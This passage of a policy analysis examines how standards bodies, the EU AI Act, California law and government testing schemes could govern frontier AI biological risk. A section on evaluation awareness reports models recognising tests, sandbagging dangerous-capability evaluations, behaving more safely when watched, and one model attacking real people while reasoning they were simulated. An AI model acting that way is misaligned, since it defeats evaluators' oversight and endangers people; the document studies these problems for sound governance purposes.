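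According to GovAI, without common rules, providers use different methods, baselines and formats for biological evaluations, which makes the results hard for outsiders to compare. Evaluations have also focused on the public version of a model and less consistently covered "trusted access" programmes, which may give selected users a version with different risks. An auditor who tested only the public version could miss those risks.

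The Code deals with these uncertainties through the safety margin. The margin must allow for testing that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, later improvements, and safeguards that people might get round. Providers must also update their report if, for example, extra tools or computing power materially change what the model can do. This is sensible, but the margin only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so one provider could act at half the dangerous level and another at nine-tenths.

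### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is a further problem that has grown as models have become more capable. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could use this ability to underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or to appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

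AI models now often recognize that they might be undergoing a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

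The figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, because a model can consider the possibility that it is in a test, as this one correctly did, without acting on it. Anthropic's own figure is closer to what an auditor needs. The company had each transcript from its automated behavioural audits reviewed with tools that examine a model's internal states. In 43% of them, a judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that the wording is confusing and that the company gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

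Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. If this holds for newer models, ordinary tests make them look safer than they are. An auditor couldn't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the size of the effect presumably varies between models and tests.

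These findings mostly concern alignment, so the 96% figure may not apply to tests of biological knowledge. But the same weakness could affect both tests in the illustrative process clause. A model that recognised the capability test might answer badly on purpose to stay under the threshold. One that recognised the independent team might refuse more firmly than it would with a real attacker. A filter that screens messages separately from the model is probably less exposed to this, which is a good reason to test the filter by itself as well.

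In an audit, a developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a failed test because the model thought the test wasn't real, although the same belief is a good reason to doubt a pass. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

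Evaluators could judge a pass better with more access to the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, so that they can look for test awareness the model doesn't express and see whether altering its internal states changes its behaviour. A committee could add this to the process clause: "The evaluator shall repeat the tests after suppressing signs of test awareness, and shall report both results." This would be auditable, though the evaluator could never be certain of having suppressed all the awareness. The developer would also have to give up some secrecy. The Code's rules on evaluators' access after release cover a model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. However, they allow the provider to give this access through an ordinary software interface, which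 doesn't normally expose the model's internals.

### Useful process or certified paperwork?

Given these problems, a committee could wait until it can write a reliable performance clause, or it could start with process clauses. The case for starting with process clauses is that developers are already releasing models. A process clause can at least ensure that a company looks for biological risks, sets its threshold before it sees the results, and has someone with the power to say no. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the Code's lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies as state of the art. With such lists, even a company that chose weak tests would have to consider a risk it might otherwise have missed.

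Process clauses can also help measurement mature. If every developer reported the number of attempts, the tools and the comparison group in the same format, researchers could learn which tests predicted problems after release. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how far models help people with biological tasks. If a committee waited for mature tests before asking for any records, those tests might take longer to develop because nobody would have collected comparable data.

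Critics can reply that an audit of these processes certifies paperwork. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules, because compliance and frontier safety still depend partly on providers' own criteria. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. A company could stop testing just before it would have found a problem and still have complete documentation.

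A grade for a developer's framework can easily be mistaken for a grade of the company's practice. One criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is headed "The company has a strong risk culture". Frameworks are graded on whether they commit to building such a culture or include components of one, such as training and safety drills. This is a fair way to grade a document, and the paper's title makes clear that it evaluates frameworks. But a reader who saw only the heading and the score might think that somebody had observed the company's culture. The Code gives a better indicator as an example, an anonymous survey showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, although it doesn't set a minimum result.

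The critics are right that a certificate would cover the developer's procedure and not the model's behaviour, as with the hiring firm's bias test. The certificate could do harm if customers or governments overlooked this difference and became less vigilant.

That is a reason to word the certificate narrowly, but the clauses still have value. Martino Lena's own proposal, a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible without dictating them, is also a process requirement, so the disagreement is mostly about which processes to require. The useful ones seem to be those that can produce a result the developer doesn't want, such as an outside team's report that the developer can't veto, or a threshold that stops a release. A clause that only requires a company to "consider" biological risk can't produce such a result.

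A developer that writes its own thresholds can also raise them, so thresholds need one more protection. The Code requires a log of how and why a framework has changed, and the AI Office receives the full text. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A committee could add: "If the developer raises a threshold within six months before a release, it shall publish the old value, the new value and the model's result against both." An auditor could check this from three documents, without judging how dangerous the model is.

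## Whether standards bodies could produce and enforce such requirements

Even a well-written clause on biological weapons needs a committee to adopt it before it goes out of date and an authority to enforce it. Standards bodies can adopt clauses, but they have no inspectors and can't stop a company from releasing a model, so they rely on laws, contracts and certification bodies for enforcement.

### How far AI moves while a committee works

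The European Commission first asked for AI standards on 22 May 2023. EN 18286, the first to gain legal effect, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The process took about 41 months.

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. METR's older estimate was seven months (*METR Time Horizons*, blog post).

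| Doubling time | Doublings in 41 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 41 / 7 = 5.9 | About 58 times |
| 3.6 months | 41 / 3.6 = 11.4 | About 2,700 times |

If a model could do one-hour tasks when the Commission made its request, then at the slower pace its successors could do 58-hour tasks by the time of the citation. At the faster pace, they could do tasks that take a person well over a year of full-time work.

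The actual growth was probably between the two, because progress sped up during the period. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. At the faster pace, that would mean between 10 and 13 doublings. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

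In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that real work is much messier than a benchmark. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, the table overstates how much more useful AI became while the committee was working.

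Tests written into a standard would go out of date quickly. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in its early 2026 update, so a committee that had written the original tasks into a standard would have had to amend it. Other clauses would last much longer. For example, a requirement that an executive who doesn't run products sign or refuse each release can apply however capable the model is. METR's measurements also don't show how fast biological risk grows, because they mostly cover work on software.

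EN 18286 is also a single, unusual case. The Commission asked for it before the AI Act was final, and the draft failed its first vote. But another standard might not be much faster. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for European standards from six years to four, which is still longer than EN 18286 took.

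A committee could reduce the problem by putting only the lasting requirements in the standard and referring to a list of tests that a specialist body keeps up to date. However, each change to the list would change developers' obligations without a vote. In Europe, such changes might also bypass the Commission's check of the text, the step that gives a standard its legal effect.

### Legal hooks in Europe and California

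The AI Act already allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Under Article 40 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), a model that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's duties on such models, as far as the standard covers them. The Commission must request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models only "as applicable", which seems to leave it some discretion.

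The European Commission doesn't appear to have used that discretion so far. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers only high-risk systems, and a Commission web page available in May 2026 still described the standards in development as focusing specifically on these systems. In April, CEN and CENELEC (2026) summarised the EU's standardisation programme for the year. The summary lists AI first among the programme's five priorities but mentions no request for general-purpose models. This omission is weak evidence by itself, but the Commission consulted the standards bodies and several other organisations before its 2025 request, so a second request would probably have attracted attention.

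The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027. Several of the standards it covers are unfinished, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it, and could add general-purpose models then. If the Commission requested standards for these models in March 2027 and the first standard again took 41 months, developers would have it in August 2030.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act lets providers of the most capable models rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Following the standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which following the code does not.

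A standard that came too early could make the public less safe. Suppose it contained a weak test for biological risk and a model passed. The AI Office would then have to show that the model broke the law despite conforming to the standard. The Commission could withdraw its citation of the standard, but only after somebody noticed that the test was weak.

California takes a different approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act's main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

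The act doesn't require a developer to adopt any particular standard. A developer could presumably explain that it had considered one and rejected it. But if it commits to a standard in its framework and then ignores it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A standard from any organisation could therefore become enforceable in California without a government request. However, a developer can leave the state less to enforce by promising less in its framework.

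Developers can also write one document for both jurisdictions. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI relates its practices to the EU Code and the California act. OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. These thresholds closely follow the California act's. They give an auditor a clear measure of severity, but not of how likely an event must be before the company has to act.

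### What committees are writing

The international and American committees have started projects relevant to frontier safety, but none had produced a finished standard as of the latest available reports.

| Project | Organisation | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | SC 42 | Benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave | In development in May 2026 |
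| Safety of AI models, systems and applications | SC 42 | Safety in general | Preliminary work item in May 2026 |
| INCITS 594 | INCITS, a US standards committee | Managing risks unique to frontier AI | Inviting participants in June 2026 |
| Zero Draft on testing | NIST | Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Outline open to comments in September 2025 |

Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 as a common way to test generative AI. W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on the country's own testing tools and that SC 42 discussed it at its April meeting. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*, the standard should make results easier to reproduce and to compare between organisations and countries. This would help in biological evaluations, where one developer may allow ten attempts at a task and another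 50. But a shared test method doesn't determine which result should stop a release.

The second SC 42 project is at an earlier stage. It is a preliminary work item, which ISO uses for subjects that aren't ready for a formal proposal, so national bodies haven't yet voted on whether to develop a standard.

INCITS 594 comes closest to a frontier-safety standard. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems that covers all of risk management and threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. INCITS also represents US interests in SC 42's work, so the framework's text could later become an international proposal. It is too early to tell whether the framework will contain thresholds or mainly a requirement that developers set their own.

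NIST, the US agency behind the AI Risk Management Framework, is trying to speed up the first stage of committee work. In its Zero Drafts project, it writes a preliminary text, collects comments, and passes the result to a standards body to develop. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by leading AI developers, supports the project in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) but argues that testing frontier models differs from testing other AI. If so, one general standard on testing may not be enough.

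NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Having both tasks in one agency is useful because testers who find that a test doesn't work can tell the people about to standardise it.

JTC 21 has no comparable project in its public programme. In 2025 it had to pause new work unrelated to the Commission's request, so a frontier-safety proposal would probably need a new request first. Its existing drafts wouldn't fill the gap, as *Lost in Vagueness* found in November 2025 that the European plans for robustness left generative and general-purpose models largely uncovered.

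A standards committee could build on developers' existing safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and finds that they have much in common, including plans for updates. The frameworks differ most where a standard would need agreement. For example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others, while NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields.

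*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' frameworks with established risk standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) continues this work and recommends starting from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writing safety standards, rather than the general risk standard ISO 31000. Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which avoids the problem that made ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act. It would give a committee a vocabulary and a procedure, but no way to measure how much a model helps an attacker.

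### Expertise and industry influence

Cihon (2019) made an early case for international standards in *Standards for AI Governance*. Cihon argued that they could spread safety practices across borders, partly because trade rules encourage countries to use them, and could build trust between developers and between states. But Cihon thought market-driven committees were unlikely to deal with the most serious risks by themselves, and urged AI researchers and developers to take part.

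Some standards bodies have done so, but perhaps not enough. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) introduces Gealy, a former spacecraft engineer who works at SaferAI, a French non-profit. He edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, leads SC 42's preliminary work on safety, and co-edits the European risk management standard. Having the same person work on all three texts helps keep them consistent. It also suggests that few people know both frontier risks and committee procedure, and that the work could suffer if one of them left.

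General-purpose models also do not fit the usual structure of a product standard well. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) treated them as a separate problem from risk assessment and risk mitigation, and warned that precise standards are hard to write for such a new and complex technology. The European request requires drafters to consider risks "in view of their intended purpose". A melanoma detector has an intended purpose that a committee can test, but a model that writes software, answers medical questions and discusses virology doesn't have one in the same sense.

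Industry influence is harder to avoid in standards for the most capable models than in standards for hiring software, because only a few companies train those models and their staff have much of the relevant knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director welcomed INCITS 594 in ANSI's announcement and was due to moderate a session on it in July. INCITS's 2024 list of participants includes Apple, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

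It also includes the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, a university and a non-profit concerned with existential risk. But it's hard to tell from the membership who writes the text. A developer can assign an employee to a committee for years, which most universities and non-profits can't do. Companies would have an interest in clauses that describe what they already do. To spot such clauses, outsiders would need to know who drafted each one and who employs the participants.

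A committee without AI developers could easily write an unworkable standard. For example, it might require testers to switch off a safeguard that developers can't separate from the model. Developers' knowledge seems essential for describing tests, but much less important for deciding how much risk the public should accept.

### Secrecy and auditors' access

A standard on biological risk would have to leave out test questions that could inform an attacker. It would also leave out details that developers consider commercially sensitive, and outsiders could find those omissions harder to judge.

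METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence this second kind of secrecy can remove. METR had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The assessment reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

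METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are but can't check METR's reasoning there. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second assessor might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

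Anthropic made no redactions in METR's earlier review of one of its risk reports, but the reviewers worked only from an internal report. The two cases suggest that deeper access gives an auditor better evidence but also exposes more material that the company may want to redact. A standard could partly resolve this by requiring the developer to show the full evidence to a second assessor or an authority, even if the public never sees it. It could also require a list of redactions like METR's.

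Accreditation would need to change too. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can qualify with as little as one year of work on AI systems, which is hardly enough to judge a biological evaluation. The AI Office, working outside the standards system, has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence (the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and has asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, which presumably place evaluators inside a company (the European Commission's *Call for participants*). An international standard could later turn the results of this work into criteria that accreditation bodies apply everywhere.

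### International reach

The biggest advantage of standards bodies may be their international membership. IDM reports that more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and China, sent experts to SC 42's meeting in Singapore. Few other organisations bring these countries together to agree on technical text about AI. A country can also adopt an international standard unchanged, so it does not have to find its own experts.

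A country can adopt a standard without its developers following it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on their capacity to set standards, and its criteria include publishing national AI standards or identical copies of international ones. These are useful signs of administrative capacity, but a country could meet the criteria with standards on vocabulary and data quality while its leading developer did no testing for biological risk.

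A body with wide membership may also be poorly suited to choosing thresholds. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI. It rates the governments that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024 as high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. It describes this group as best suited to standards that reflect a shared appetite for risk, such as safety thresholds. It also includes a globally inclusive group like SC 42 as an option and suggests that several groups could work in parallel.

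This division makes some sense, because countries that disagree about acceptable risk can still agree on how to report a test. However, China did not sign the Seoul declaration, so a threshold agreed by the signatories would bind Chinese developers only if those countries put it into law and the developers wanted to sell there.

### Codes, testing institutes and pre-release access

Governments have found quicker ways to write rules for frontier models. The table compares them using METR's current figure of one doubling every 3.6 months.

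| Route | Time to write | Doublings | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | 41 months | 11.4 | Anyone who buys or requests it |
| EU Code of Practice | About 9 months, to July 2025 | 2.5 | Anyone |
| Hazard levels in a US proposal | 6 months, if adopted | 1.7 | Anyone |
| US framework for pre-release testing | June to August 2026 | Less than 1 | Not the public |

The Code took less than a quarter as long as EN 18286, mainly because the Commission's appointed experts could finish it without a vote by national bodies. Unlike a standards body, the AI Office can also enforce the duties behind the Code. But the drafters let companies set the most important thresholds, so the Code may have been finished quickly partly because it avoided the hardest decisions. EN 18286 also avoids the hardest decisions.

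Government testing institutes can keep up with new models better than standards committees can. The UK AI Security Institute can design a test for a particular model, keep the questions secret, and change them for the next one, while a committee can't do any of this quickly. But an institute's findings aren't requirements, so the developer still decides whether to release the model unless a law or agreement specifies what follows from a bad result.

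Testing could also come before standards instead of replacing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that institutes running evaluations will discover where they need common methods. Its example is the British and American institutes, which agreed to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. If two institutes tested the same model and got different results, they would quickly learn which details a standard has to specify.

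The US scheme for pre-release access was the fastest. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations with companies in early July. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear by the end of that month. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

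Hess also questioned, with good reason, whether the scheme was truly voluntary. An October Lawfare analysis described how the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. No standards body has comparable power. But the government's framework is secret, so outside auditors can't check a developer against it, and other developers can't learn from it what the government considers unsafe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence. That argument applies to a secret government review as well as to a company's own assurances.

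In October, the White House and several AI companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Joint Commitment is public but voluntary, so a company could presumably leave when keeping a commitment became expensive.

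*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would give the government a larger role. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, similar to the biosafety levels used for laboratories. They would publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, following the model of bank and nuclear supervision.

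This would remove the developer's freedom to choose its own threshold, and the examiners wouldn't have to wait for a company to offer access. Six months seems optimistic, however, because specialists still haven't agreed on how to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, and a government deadline wouldn't change that. The agencies could publish provisional levels and correct them after each round of testing, which would be much easier for them than for a committee that needs a new vote for every change.
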